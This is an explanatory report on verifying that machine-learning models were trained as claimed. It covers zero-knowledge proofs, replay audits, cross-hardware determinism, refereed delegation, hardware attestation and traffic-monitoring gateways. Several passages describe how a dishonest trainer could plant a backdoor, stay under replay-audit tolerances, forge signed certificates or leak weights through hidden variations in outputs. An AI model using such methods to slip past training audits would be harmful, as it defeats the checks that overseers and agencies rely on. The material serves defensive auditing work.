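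ZKBoost lets a trainer prove that XGBoost produced a set of trees without repeating the search that built them. Repeating the search inside a proof would take a great deal of computation, because the trainer would have to sort records into branches without revealing where any of them went. Instead, the trainer sends every record down every finished tree, adds up the gradients from the leaves to the root, and proves that each branch uses the best available question and each leaf has the right value. Because all the trees already exist, the trainer can check them in parallel. Melissaris and colleagues prove that this check accepts a model exactly when the training algorithm would have produced it. A simplified version for random forests, another type of tree model, ran three to six times as fast as Sparrow, the closest earlier system, and also hid the shape of the trees.

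The shortcut works because a verifier can recognise the best question once someone points it out. A verifier can't recognise the correct final weights of a neural network in this way, so the other systems have to go through the run step by step. ZKBoost also uses a proof in which the trainer and verifier exchange messages. This convinces the verifier who took part, but the transcript may not convince a court or another agency.

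### What an accepted proof leaves open

An accepted proof does not show that the data is trustworthy, and because the records are secret, the verifier would not notice if half of them had the wrong labels. The trainer could even construct the dataset so that honest training on it produces a hidden behaviour. To rule that out, the verifier needs evidence about the records themselves, such as the health agency's signature on the same commitment *d*.

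The proof also doesn't show what happened before the first step. VeriLoRA takes the original language model as given, so its proof would look the same if someone had trained that model on stolen records or planted a backdoor in it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* starts from a public model, so at least anyone can examine the starting point. Even when a proof reaches back to random initial weights, an earlier unproved run can affect the final model. The company could train a model on forbidden data, use it to label a fresh set of admission notes, and commit to those notes as its dataset. Every step of the proved run would still be correct. As before, the company could also discard runs whose seed it disliked.

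The proved run can still differ from the one on the GPU. If the company trains in floating point and then proves a fixed-point version of the run, it has two models, and the proof applies only to the fixed-point one. Their weights drift apart as small rounding differences build up over thousands of steps. Evidence that this does little harm is still limited. Melissaris and colleagues found that fixed-point XGBoost came within 1% of the accuracy of the standard version on their datasets, but similar accuracy does not mean identical behaviour on every patient, and decision trees are much simpler than language models. Xia and colleagues consider it an open question whether number formats that suit proofs preserve accuracy in training. Some researchers want to avoid the conversion by proving the floating-point operations themselves. Until that is practical, the emergency agency should insist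 on receiving the fixed-point weights, check that they match the commitment *m*, and run its own tests on that model rather than on the one in the company's demonstration.

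## Checking a training run by repeating parts of it

In replay, the trainer saves the state of the run at regular intervals. The verifier picks some intervals at random, runs them again, and compares the results with the training record. This avoids the heavy computation of zero-knowledge proofs and the switch to fixed-point numbers. The extra computation is usually a fraction of that used for training, or a small multiple of it. But the verifier has to see the weights and data for the intervals it repeats, and it learns nothing about the ones it skips.

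The company can accept those terms when it checks its cloud provider, because it already holds the patient records and will own the model. It only needs to rent a few GPUs elsewhere. The emergency agency has no right to see the records, so it would need either another party to do the replay or a combination of replay and zero-knowledge proofs, such as the one Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose.

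### What the trainer has to keep

Engineers call a saved state a checkpoint. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *ReplayAudit*, a system for auditing outsourced fine-tuning, that a checkpoint needs more than the weights. The trainer must also save the optimiser's running averages, its step counters, the state of the random-number generator, and the run's position in the learning-rate schedule and the data. If any of these is missing, an honest rerun can follow a different path even if it starts from the right weights.

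Suppose the trainer saves a checkpoint every five steps and the verifier picks step 35. The verifier loads the checkpoint from step 30, confirms that it matches the hash in the training record, runs steps 31 to 35 on the recorded batches, and compares the result with the trainer's checkpoint from step 35. Saving checkpoints less often reduces the trainer's storage but gives the verifier more steps to repeat for each pick.

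Xia and colleagues tried this on a 100-step fine-tuning run of a 7-billion-weight model. They planted three false entries: a wrong loss at step 19, a wrong figure for the size of the weight change at step 35, and a skipped update at step 51. Once the record was final, the verifier drew ten steps at random. The first seven passed. The eighth, step 35, failed because the recorded size of the weight change was zero and the rerun gave about 0.085. The verifier stopped there, so it never reached the skipped update, but it caught that entry in a separate test aimed at step 51.

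Training took 363 seconds and this partial audit took 145, or 40% as long. For a longer training run, the percentage would be much smaller, because a long run needs no more checks than a short one.

### Proof-of-Learning and its distance threshold

Hengrui Jia and colleagues published an early system of this kind, Proof-of-Learning, in 2021. Instead of comparing hashes, their verifier measured a distance, and accepted an interval if

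‖*w*(recorded) − *w*(rerun)‖ ≤ δ

One common way to measure the distance is to square the difference in each weight, add up the squares and take the square root. The threshold δ has to be large enough to accept the rounding differences that occur in an honest run.

A cheating trainer can use that allowance. If rounding in an honest run shifts each of a model's 10,000 weights by 0.001, the distance is 0.1. A trainer that moves a single weight by 0.1 and leaves the others alone produces the same distance, so no value of δ accepts the first case and rejects the second.

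*Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, a 2023 follow-up by a group that included Jia, showed that a record can pass the check without coming from honest training. According to Xia and colleagues, allowing a range of results around the honest one lets a cheater build up small shifts within that range unnoticed.

Su and colleagues measured how that region grows as the interval lengthens. Their attacker tried to change a model's answers on chosen targets while staying under a distance threshold. On the 4-billion-weight language model Qwen3-4B, the attack failed on every target when the verifier compared weights after each step. It succeeded on 31% of targets with intervals of 400 steps and on all of them with intervals of 2,000. On the image network ResNet-152, it succeeded on 60% of targets even when the verifier compared weights after each step. Su and colleagues tested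 their own version of the threshold rather than the complete 2021 system, so the numbers apply more to the general method than to that software.

A cheater could also anticipate which intervals Proof-of-Learning would check, because it reran those with the largest weight changes, on the assumption that honest updates tend to be small. *ReplayAudit* targets unusual steps less strictly, drawing four-fifths of its checks from the 15% of steps with the most unusual reports and the rest from the whole run. When the trainer cheated by quadrupling the learning rate at five steps, the method needed 12 checks for a 90% chance of picking a false step, compared with 37 for plain random sampling, and the audit took about half as long. When the trainer instead skipped five updates, which did not stand out in the reports, the method needed 46 checks and took 38% longer than plain random sampling. Plain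 random sampling is the safer default, because a verifier doesn't know in advance which kind of cheating it faces and the trainer writes the reports.

In Proof-of-Training-Data (2023), Choi and colleagues looked for a sign of honest training that takes less computation to check. For a while, a model predicts examples it has just seen better than comparable examples it hasn't seen. The verifier can therefore query a series of checkpoints to see whether this short-term memory follows the declared order of the data. The test can support a claim that certain data was used, but Liu and Sharma point out that it doesn't rule out additional, undeclared data. In the tests by Su and colleagues, the check gave no protection. The attack changed 86% of its targets on Qwen3-4B with or without it.

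### Making different machines agree exactly

If honest reruns matched bit for bit, the verifier could compare hashes and would not need a threshold. Most training software offers a deterministic mode, which makes a run repeatable on the same machine. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) stress in *OPEN-1B* that this mode does not make the result the same on a different kind of chip. A verifier using its own hardware needs results that match across kinds of chip.

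In 2024, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh proposed a way for the trainer and verifier to get matching results on different GPUs. Both compute each operation with more digits than they need and then round, which removes most small differences. Differences remain only near a rounding boundary. If one GPU gets 2.4999 and another gets 2.5001, rounding to a whole number gives 2 on the first and 3 on the second. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded in the close cases, and the verifier rounds the same way.

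According to *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), which describes a competing system, this made training the language model GPT-2 take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long. It also produced 18 megabytes of rounding decisions per step for the version with 1.5 billion weights, or 180 gigabytes over 10,000 steps. Arun and colleagues also object that nothing guarantees the differences will stay within the extra digits.

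RepOps, a software library from the company Gensyn, makes every chip do its arithmetic in the same order. This slows the computation less than one might expect, because much of the work can still run in parallel. In a matrix product, for instance, RepOps fixes only the order of the additions within each entry. The entries do not depend on one another, so the GPU can still compute thousands of them at once.

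Chips differ in more than the order of addition. Some compute *a* × *b* + *c* with one rounding at the end, while others also round after the multiplication. With two significant digits, 1.1 × 1.1 − 1.2 gives 0.01 the first way and 0 the second. RepOps always uses separate roundings. Apple's GPUs replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, so RepOps makes other chips do the same. It also calculates each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence, because the usual generators give different numbers on different hardware.

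Donaghy and colleagues, who also work at Gensyn, used RepOps to train a complete language model with 1.61 billion weights on 400 billion tokens. They split the text into passages and numbered them in a fixed order. With *R* workers, worker *r* takes the passages whose numbers leave a remainder of *r* when divided by *R*. Changing the number of GPUs changes which worker reads a passage, but not which passages belong to a training step.

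Donaghy and colleagues published the data, the code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every hundredth step. A volunteer can repeat a step on one consumer GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer, and should get exactly the published hash. No volunteer could repeat the whole run, which had roughly 85,000 steps, so they want many people to check different parts. Once honest volunteers have covered every step, they will have found any false one, whereas a single verifier sampling steps at random could miss it. Until then, there may be steps that nobody has checked, even though their hashes are public. The scheme also requires public data, so the outbreak company could not use it for patient records.

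### The price of determinism

Attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others, is especially hard to make deterministic without slowing it down. *DASH* (2026) explains that in the backward pass, many processors inside the GPU each hold part of the sum for one of the gradients, and adding these parts in a fixed order makes some processors wait. *FoldAttention* (2026) reports that the deterministic modes of FlashAttention-3 and FlashAttention-4, two widely used programs for this calculation, take 24% and 19% longer than the ordinary modes.

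How much a whole training run slows down when it is made repeatable depends heavily on the software. Xia and colleagues measured 13.4% extra time for fine-tuning a 7-billion-weight model on texts of 512 tokens and 49.9% on texts of 2,048. Almost all of the extra time came from deterministic arithmetic, and recording the hashes added less than 1%. *FoldAttention* sums numbers in a way that gives the same result in any order, so the processors don't have to wait. A full training step of a 1-billion-weight model using this method took within 0.5% of the time it takes with ordinary software. Most of the slowdown from making runs repeatable on the same hardware may therefore be avoidable.

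Agreement across different hardware costs far more.

| Source | Training measured | Time compared with ordinary software | What agrees exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FoldAttention* | 1 billion weights, one full step | Within 0.5% | Repeated runs |
| Xia and colleagues | 7 billion weights, LoRA | 13.4–49.9% longer | Runs on matching hardware and software |
| Arun and colleagues | 1 billion weights, 32-bit numbers, one A100 GPU | 67% longer | Runs on different GPUs |
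| Arun and colleagues | 8 billion weights, LoRA, 32-bit numbers, one A100 GPU | 126% longer | Runs on different GPUs |
| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.61 billion weights, 48 H100 GPUs | 5.2 times as long | Runs on GPUs, ordinary processors and Apple chips |

Arun and colleagues compared RepOps with ordinary software that also used 32-bit numbers, but large training runs normally use 16-bit numbers, which are faster. RepOps was 12.2 times slower than optimised software with 16-bit numbers on one machine of eight GPUs. Donaghy and colleagues therefore trained with 8-bit numbers, which narrowed the gap to 6.8 times on one machine and 5.2 times on six. The gap was smaller on six machines partly because the slow network between them made the optimised software less efficient.

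The figure of 5.2 also leaves out the time spent hashing the model after every step. With hashing, as in the actual run, the cluster processed about 169,000 tokens per second. Ordinary software without hashing processed 1,136,000, or 6.7 times as many. A buyer who wants this kind of record should plan for that slowdown. Partly because of it, Donaghy and colleagues trained on a tenth as much text as was used for OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and their model does worse on benchmarks.

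### Settling a dispute between two trainers

If honest runs of the same job produce exactly the same result, a client can catch a single false step without repeating the run. The client gives the job to two providers and compares their final hashes. If the hashes differ, a referee with very little computing power can find out which provider is wrong. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum described this approach, called refereed delegation, for ordinary programs in 2013, and Arun and colleagues adapted it to machine learning.

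The referee looks for the first step at which the two records differ. Suppose the providers agree on the starting state of a 1,024-step run but disagree on the final state because provider B cheated at step 700. The referee asks both for their hash at the midpoint and keeps the half that they agree on at the start but not at the end.

| Round | Step compared | Same hash? | First difference lies in |
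|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Yes | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | No | 513–768 |
| 3 | 640 | Yes | 641–768 |
| 4 | 704 | No | 641–704 |
| 5 | 672 | Yes | 673–704 |
| 6 | 688 | Yes | 689–704 |
| 7 | 696 | Yes | 697–704 |
| 8 | 700 | No | 697–700 |
| 9 | 698 | Yes | 699–700 |
| 10 | 699 | Yes | 700 |

Each round halves the range, so a run of *n* steps takes log₂(*n*) rounds, rounded up, which is 20 rounds for a million steps. The method works because, in a chained record, a difference at one step carries over to every later step.

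Verde uses fewer rounds and sends more hashes in each, since a hash is tiny and an extra round takes time. For the 1,024 steps, each provider could send 32 hashes, one for every 32nd step. Both would then rerun the disputed stretch of 32 steps, about 3% of the job, and send a hash for each step.

The referee could now repeat step 700, but for a large model even one step needs a powerful GPU and many gigabytes of data. Verde therefore divides the step into operations, such as one matrix product or one ReLU. Each provider lists the operations in an agreed order, with hashes of their inputs and outputs. The Merkle root of this list is the hash of the step, so neither provider can change its list during the dispute.

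The referee finds the first entry where the lists differ. If the providers name different operations, the referee looks up the agreed model. If they name different inputs, the referee traces the input back to an earlier output or to the starting state, on which both providers agreed. If the operation and inputs match but the outputs do not, the referee performs that one operation. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

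The referee always accepts the correct result if at least one provider is honest. If both cheat in the same way, their hashes match and no dispute begins. If they cheat differently, the referee exposes one of them and accepts the other's false result. The client therefore needs providers that are unlikely to collude or share a fault, which rules out two resellers of the same data centre.

Two runs with RepOps take about 3.3 times as much computation as one ordinary run at the 67% overhead in the table, and more than ten times as much at the overhead measured for OPEN-1B. That is still far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof takes. A second cloud provider would also receive the patient records, which may be a more serious problem for the outbreak company.

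### A tolerance measured on honest runs

Su and colleagues let the trainer use ordinary fast software. They replace the single distance used in Proof-of-Learning with a more detailed comparison, and they set the tolerance from honest runs on ten kinds of GPU.

In an audit, each member of a committee replays the chosen interval to get its own final weights. It then computes the gradient on the same batch at its own final weights and at the trainer's, and sorts the entry-by-entry differences from smallest to largest. The difference must stay below a limit at each of 23 points along the sorted list, from the 1st percentile to the maximum. The limits are three times the values from the honest runs.

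A large difference in a few places raises the top of the list, while a small difference everywhere raises the middle. An acceptable total therefore can't mask either one, as it masked the single altered weight in the earlier example. Checking all 24.9 million gradient entries in the main experiment took 7.3 seconds per step, so the committee can instead check a random sample of 200,000, drawn after the trainer has committed to its results. This is about 200 times faster, but it reintroduces a small risk that a difference confined to a handful of entries could fall outside the sample.

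Su and colleagues tested five classes of attack, four of which were simple deviations such as dropping a tenth of each batch or altering the input data. The check rejected every attacked interval and no honest one. The differences were typically 700 to 2 million times the limit, so these deviations were easy to detect.

The fifth attacker knew the limits and pushed the model towards chosen wrong answers as hard as the limits allowed. It changed 86 of 100 answers on Qwen3-4B when there was no check, but none under the check, even with intervals of 2,000 steps. This is the most convincing of the five results, although an attacker with a better strategy might do more.

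These results apply only to intervals that the committee opens. With 2,000 steps per interval, a run of a million steps has 500 intervals, and an audit of 5% opens 25 of them. One estimate, for a five-member committee and the fine-tuning of 24.9 million weights, is that the audit adds 14.3% to the computation. It cuts the trainer's storage by a factor of 1,996 compared with saving every step, from about 100 terabytes to 50 gigabytes. But the audit misses cheating confined to one interval 95% of the time.

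Honest trainers can also fail the check. In tests by Su and colleagues, limits calibrated on a set of mathematics problems wrongly rejected 1.1% of honest intervals when the training data changed to general instructions. If such errors are independent, an audit of 25 intervals would fail an honest trainer about one time in four. The verifier should therefore recalibrate for each new dataset. When the data stayed the same, most of the other changes tested caused wrong rejections in at most 0.1% of intervals.

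The protocol assumes that most committee members are honest and that whoever sets the limits does so honestly. It covers only deviations that show up in the gradients, and it excludes attacks on the optimiser state. It also does not keep data private, so it is unsuitable for the health agency's records.

### Deposits and penalties

Since the audit misses most isolated cheats, Su and colleagues make cheating a bad bet. The provider pays a deposit before it starts. If any opened interval fails, it loses its fee and some or all of the deposit. Honest work pays better when

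(*p* − *η*)(*R* + *L*) > *S* + (1 − *p*)*V*

Here *p* is the chance of catching the cheat and *η* the chance of wrongly rejecting an honest run. *R* is the fee, *L* the penalty, *S* the money that cheating saves, and *V* whatever else the provider gains if its cheating goes undetected.

Suppose the company pays its cloud provider $10,000, the audit opens 5% of the intervals, and *η* is 0.5%. The provider saves about $20 by faking one interval out of 500. The left side is 0.045 × $10,000 = $450 even without a deposit, so the fee alone is enough to deter the provider from cheating. If someone would pay the provider $1 million to plant a backdoor in that interval, the right side rises to about $950,000, and the penalty would have to be about $21 million.

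Deposits therefore work well against providers that skip work to save money. They do little against an attacker who values a hidden change to an emergency-warning model far more than the fee, and least of all against a foreign intelligence service. Against such attackers, the verifier has to raise *p* by opening many more intervals or having a second provider repeat the entire run.

### A certificate written during training

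Liu and Sharma repeat steps during the training run, so nobody has to keep checkpoints for a later audit. Their program, Witnesses, runs next to the trainer's code. After each step, it records short summaries of the batch and of the weights and optimiser state before and after. It then hashes the record to draw a random number, which it uses to select about 1% of steps to repeat. It signs each record, and the chain of signed records forms a certificate that anyone can check on an ordinary processor.

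Hashing all the weights at every step would be slow; it took Donaghy and colleagues about 6 seconds per step. Witnesses first reduces each weight matrix to a much smaller one, called a sketch, by multiplying it by a fixed set of random directions. For example, if a row has three weights and the single direction is (1, 2, 2)/3, adding 3 to the first weight changes the sketch by 1. Adding 2 to the first weight and subtracting 1 from the second changes it by (2 − 2)/3 = 0, so that change goes undetected. To go undetected, a change must alter at least two weights in the same row when there is one direction, and at least 51 when there are 50.

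When the program repeats a step, it compares the sketch, the whole optimiser state and one weight chosen at random. Training on the wrong data normally changes the optimiser state, so the comparison exposes it. If a trainer tampers only with the weights, in a pattern that the sketch misses, only the check of the random weight can catch it. For a pattern involving 100 weights out of 2 billion, the proved chance of catching it at a given step is 1% × 100 / 2 billion, or one in 2 billion. Liu and Sharma tried to find such patterns by optimising directly against the sketch of a 100-million-weight model. The sketch detected every altered model they reported, but this protection is supported only by experiments, not by the proof.

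A verifier can also use the certificate to check whether the trainer used a certain passage. Witnesses hashes every fixed-length run of tokens in the training data, so the verifier hashes the passage and looks for the result in the certificate. If the hash is absent, the passage was not in the recorded training data. This works only for exact text, so a reworded test question or a reformatted patient record would not match. The check could also harm privacy, because someone who can guess the wording of a standard admission note could test whether a particular patient's note was in the data.

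In a test with a 2.02-billion-weight model on two GPUs, the check made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory. That overhead is low for a check that requires neither a second provider nor stored checkpoints.

The weak point is the key that signs the certificate, because the signing program runs on a machine whose memory and storage the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma protect the key with white-box cryptography, which scrambles a program so that someone who can inspect every instruction should still be unable to extract its secrets. They assume that the trainer cannot forge the program's behaviour, copy out its code or alter it undetected. If that assumption fails, the trainer could sign a record of a run that never took place. A public verifier could not detect this, because it checks the signed results of the replays and does not repeat any steps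 itself.

The program also shares a Python interpreter, the software that executes the training code, with the trainer. Liu and Sharma describe their protection against tampering there as "best-effort". Their formal proof assumes a secure alternative to the obfuscated program, such as a zkVM, but they measured the 1.19-fold slowdown with the obfuscated program itself. The proof therefore doesn't cover the version they timed. They built that version for a public leaderboard of research models, where breaking it may not be worth the effort. A company that sells a warning system to an emergency agency has more to gain from a forged certificate.

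## Evidence from attested hardware and outside observers

In remote attestation, a chip signs a statement about the code a machine is running, using a key that the trainer's software can't read, and a verifier elsewhere checks the statement. The evidence comes from the original run, so nobody has to repeat training steps or make the arithmetic reproducible. In one set of tests on current GPUs, the hardware protections slowed training by 11% to 24%, far less than zero-knowledge proofs would. But the verifier has to trust the companies that made the chips and anyone with physical access to them.

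### How a machine shows what it is running

At the factory, the manufacturer puts a private key in the chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key. As long as nobody extracts the private key, a signature that verifies with the public key must come from the chip.

When the machine starts, each piece of software hashes the next one before handing over control. The firmware hashes the boot loader, the boot loader hashes the operating system, and so on. Engineers call these hashes measurements. The chip keeps them in registers that software can add to but not overwrite. To add a measurement *m*, the chip computes

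new value = H( old value ‖ *m* )

This is the same chaining as in the training record, so a program that loads later can't erase the trace of one that loaded earlier.

The verifier then sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs a report containing this number and the current register values. Without the random number, the company could save a report made while the machine ran approved software and present it again after changing the software. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), a reference design from the internet standards body IETF, also allows synchronised clocks to show that a report is recent. Because a training report may be read months after the machine has shut down, the emergency agency can send its random number before the run and have the program include it in the final report.

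Finally, the verifier checks the signature, traces the certificate back to the manufacturer, and compares the register values with the ones it expects. Anyone the verifier trusts can produce the expected values by building the same software from public source code and hashing the result. A match shows which software the machine loaded, but that software could still contain a bug or a backdoor.

Attestation can also control access to the data. In *GOAT* (2020), an early system for outsourced training, the data owner sends the decryption key only after attestation succeeds. The health agency could do the same with its patient records, so a machine running the wrong program would never receive the key.

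### Tying the weights to the data

Startup measurements don't show what the program did afterwards, so an auditor with only those measurements would have to rerun the job to confirm that it produced a given model. *ExclaveFL* (2024), a system for joint training by organisations that keep their own data, addresses this problem. One solution is for the attested program to hash everything it reads and writes, and include those hashes in the signed report.

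AICert, the prototype that Aguirre and Millet announced in 2024, works this way. It uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component available in most servers. Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* gives the sequence:

1. AICert rents a cloud machine and starts it from a fixed, public disk image, which the TPM measures.
2. AICert's server program hashes the original model, the data and the settings into register 14.
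3. The program runs the fine-tuning.
4. It hashes the finished weights into register 8.
5. It requests a signed report of all the registers, which becomes the certificate.

If the company secretly adds 5,000 records to the agreed dataset, the server program hashes the larger dataset, and the value in register 14 no longer matches the agreed hash. If the company replaces the server program with one that always records the agreed hash, the startup measurements change. If it swaps the weights after training, the new weights' hash differs from the one in register 8.

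*GOAT* puts the same link into a single value, which its attested program signs if it has found no violation:

H( H(*w*) ‖ version ‖ H(dataset) ‖ client's public key )

AICert's software can check the startup measurements automatically, but it has no list of correct hashes for each customer's data and weights, so Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules* tells users to compare those hashes themselves. For some inputs, the instructions use SHA-1, an older hash function. Researchers published two different files with the same SHA-1 hash in 2017, so a dishonest company might be able to prepare two datasets that this comparison can't distinguish. A real deployment should use SHA-256 throughout. The certificate's figure for computing power should also be treated with caution, because it comes from the training software's own count, not a hardware meter.

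When announced, AICert worked only for fine-tuning with public data on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and no third party had audited it. Its design also requires trusting the cloud provider, which runs the machines and supplies a virtual TPM. AICert could therefore help the emergency agency check the company, but not help the company check its cloud provider. A TPM doesn't encrypt the machine's memory, so someone who controls the host could interfere with the run after startup.

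### Confidential computing on GPUs

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor that isolates a program's code and data while it runs, encrypts them in memory, and can produce attestations. Intel and AMD sell server processors that protect a whole virtual machine this way, so the cloud provider's system software can't read or alter what is inside. NVIDIA's confidential computing extends the protection to GPUs. The verifier checks one attestation report for the virtual machine and another for the GPU.

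Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write that the system encrypts data copied between the processor and the GPU, the commands that tell the GPU what to run, and traffic between GPUs over NVIDIA's NVLink connections. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, treat the GPU's own memory as trusted because it sits inside the chip package, where tampering is difficult.

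How well this covers several GPUs depends on their generation. For the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, NVIDIA offers a mode that places eight GPUs and the four switches connecting them in one protected virtual machine. Attestation covers the switches too, but the NVLink traffic between the GPUs is unencrypted. A reply on NVIDIA's developer forum, under *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, confirms that a physical attack could expose that traffic. The newer Blackwell generation has circuits for encrypting NVLink traffic. NVIDIA's release notes from August 2025 still listed Blackwell only for single-GPU use, but by June 2026 Asad and Grunseid had tested eight B200 GPUs together with encrypted links. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the next generation extends the protection to a whole rack.

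Asad and Grunseid, who work at the vendor Confidential.ai, ran the same training jobs on one server with the protection on and off.

| Training job on eight B200 GPUs | Ordinary step | Protected step | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion weights, 16-bit numbers | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion weights, 8-bit numbers | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| About 43 billion weights, only some of them active for each token | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

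They attribute all of the extra time to encrypted traffic between GPUs, which exchange results throughout every training step. Well-configured systems that only answered users' requests lost 1% to 3% of their speed, so their results are a poor guide for budgeting a training run. The tests measured only speed, not whether the protection would withstand an attack.

Lee and colleagues had reported much larger slowdowns a year earlier. A training step of GPT-2-XL on four GPUs took 41.6 times as long with protection. NVIDIA had not yet released the software for protected training on several GPUs, so the researchers imitated the encryption with their own programs. The GPUs exchanged gradients 142 times per step, and each exchange took 12 encryption and authentication operations, or 1,704 per step. Sending fewer, larger packets cut the slowdown to about three times. Blackwell's dedicated circuits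 avoid much of this work, so the 2026 measurements are the better guide for a company that rents B200s.

Neither team measured protected training across several servers, which the largest models need. In confidential mode, a network card can't read GPU memory directly, so data has to pass through the processors at both ends. Asad and Grunseid found that encryption made copies between processor and GPU 15 to 19 times slower. A standard now in development would let GPUs and network cards join the protected environment directly. For now, the outbreak company can expect a modest slowdown if its job fits on one server, but there is little evidence about how much a larger job would slow down.

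### Certified private training on older GPUs

Many GPUs in use, including the A100, have no trusted execution environment (TEE). *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, September 2026) describes a design in which a TEE in an ordinary server processor supervises such a GPU. The paper applies the design to differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the finished model.

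In this form of training, the computer calculates a separate gradient for each record and shrinks any gradient longer than a limit *C*. It then sums the gradients, adds random noise, and updates the weights. The noise hides each patient's contribution but makes the model less accurate. The company therefore has a reason to leave out the noise while still claiming that the model protects privacy.

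The TEE keeps the official copy of the weights, the optimiser state and the source of the noise. At each step, the GPU computes the average of the shortened gradients and commits to it. The TEE rejects any average longer than *C*, with a tiny allowance for rounding. It then chooses secretly and at random, with probability *p*, whether to recompute the gradient itself. It reveals the noise for that step only after the GPU has committed, so the trainer can't tailor a false gradient to cancel the noise.

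With *p* = 10%, the usual formula for random checks gives the TEE a 99.5% chance of catching at least one false gradient if there are 50, but only a 10% chance if there is just one.

A cheating trainer could try to hide a small push in every step, within the tolerance for rounding differences. To limit this, the TEE keeps a running total of the discrepancies in the steps it checks and stops the run if the total gets too high. When a discrepancy is unusually large, the TEE recomputes the step with 64-bit numbers, then either rejects the step or counts it towards a separate limit. For GPT-2, the chance that a trainer could hide pushes adding up to more than 9.5 times *C* and still receive a certificate is at most 5%. Ge and colleagues estimate that pushes of that size would help an attacker about as much as 9.5 completely false gradients. Honest runs could also fail, but the researchers estimated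 that risk on only one new run after fixing the limits.

The checks run in the background while training continues, and the TEE issues a certificate only after all of them have passed. With *p* = 10%, the system took 4.4% to 14.9% longer than ordinary private training when fine-tuning GPT-2 and RoBERTa, language models with fewer than 400 million weights, on one GPU. Running everything inside the TEE would have taken 8 to 9.2 times as long. Checks slowed training more for an image model, where checking just 2% of the steps added 13% to the training time. By the formula, checking at that rate would catch a run with 50 false gradients only about 64% of the time.

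Ge and colleagues accept the risk of missing a few false gradients because, in their experiments, attackers gained little from them. Fifty false gradients improved the model's score by less than one point on every task but one, where the gain was about 2.3 points. But those attackers wanted a more accurate model, and someone who wanted to expose a particular patient could do much more damage. Privacy loss is measured by a number called ε, where lower means more private. In the worst case, *M* false steps out of *T*, with *N* records, multiply ε by about

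√( 1 + (*M*/*T*)(4*N*² − 1) )

With 10,000 records and 10,000 training steps, one false step could multiply ε by 200 and leave almost no privacy guarantee. Ge and colleagues call this case extremely pessimistic, and a company that only wants accuracy has little reason to attempt it. If the health agency distrusts the company's motives, it should still demand a higher checking rate. The GPU also handles the records unencrypted, so the design hides them from an outside auditor but not from the company.

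### Trust in chip makers and physical security

Attestation relies on a secret signing key, and *ExclaveFL* warns that an attacker who obtains this key can undermine the integrity of the attestation reports. Researchers have extracted attestation keys from machines they had physical access to. Intel and AMD responded that their products do not aim to protect against physical attacks of this kind.

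The location of the machines therefore matters. If the outbreak company trained the model on its own servers, it would have physical control of the chips used to check its claims. The emergency agency would get stronger evidence from a data centre with guards and access logs, run by someone with no stake in the result. The agency should also check whether the manufacturer has withdrawn trust in the chip's key or firmware version.

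The manufacturer itself could put a backdoor in the chip or certify a key that someone else holds. Most companies buying a model can accept that risk, but a government checking a rival may not, particularly if the manufacturer is based in the rival's country.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that hardware for such checks should aim to reveal tampering, as international nuclear inspections do, rather than provide absolute protection. This would help an inspector who can visit the machines, but a customer who only receives a certificate would not see the evidence of tampering. Ansari also considers on-chip meters for computing power not yet ready. By one estimate, they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and it would take another four years for enough chips to have them.

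### Recording the traffic outside the cluster

A verifier who doesn't trust the trainer's chips can instead monitor the traffic entering and leaving the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, ICML 2026) proposes a gateway that hashes the contents of all this traffic. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the trainer has to keep the original data. Later, the verifier picks some hashes and the trainer sends the matching data to a separate secure facility, which repeats the computation without showing the data to the verifier.

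Each side might suspect the gateway of working for the other. The trainer could hide messages in the timing or technical headers of its traffic, and the verifier could use the hash line to extract trade secrets. The gateway therefore sends traffic on a fixed schedule and replaces header values that could be chosen freely with random numbers that both sides generate together. Passive optical splitters, which copy light without any computing, let each side watch what the other's equipment sends.

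As a result, neither side has to trust a processor that the other supplied. Cankaya and colleagues chose this approach because it is hard to convince two rivals that a chip can be trusted. According to a 2026 survey they cite, no single way of checking a chip's design and manufacture is enough against a highly capable adversary.

Hashing about 100 network packets together stops the verifier from using the hashes to guess short messages. Even under wasteful assumptions, storing a year of traffic from 100,000 GPUs would take about €22.5 million worth of hard drives, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

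The hashes can't show what happened inside the cluster. A trainer could run a secret job there, and the gateway is meant only to make it hard to get the results out. The trainer could still leak them by hiding information in the small random variations of a model's ordinary answers. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak a one-terabyte model this way in under three days, unless the verifier can reproduce the answers exactly. The design also depends on inspectors to rule out hidden cables and radio links, and nobody has yet built the complete device.

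Cankaya and colleagues designed the gateway for clusters that answer customers' requests. If it were used around a training cluster, its hashes could establish which patient records went in and which weights came out, but they wouldn't record the training steps. Recording those steps would require further taps on the links between the GPUs, which the team plans to describe separately.

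## A proposal for proving the largest training runs

A government that wants to inspect or limit the largest training runs has to check claims by companies or rival states that refuse to show their models and data. Zero-knowledge proofs would allow it to check those claims while the models and data stay secret, but researchers disagree about whether anyone could afford them at this scale.

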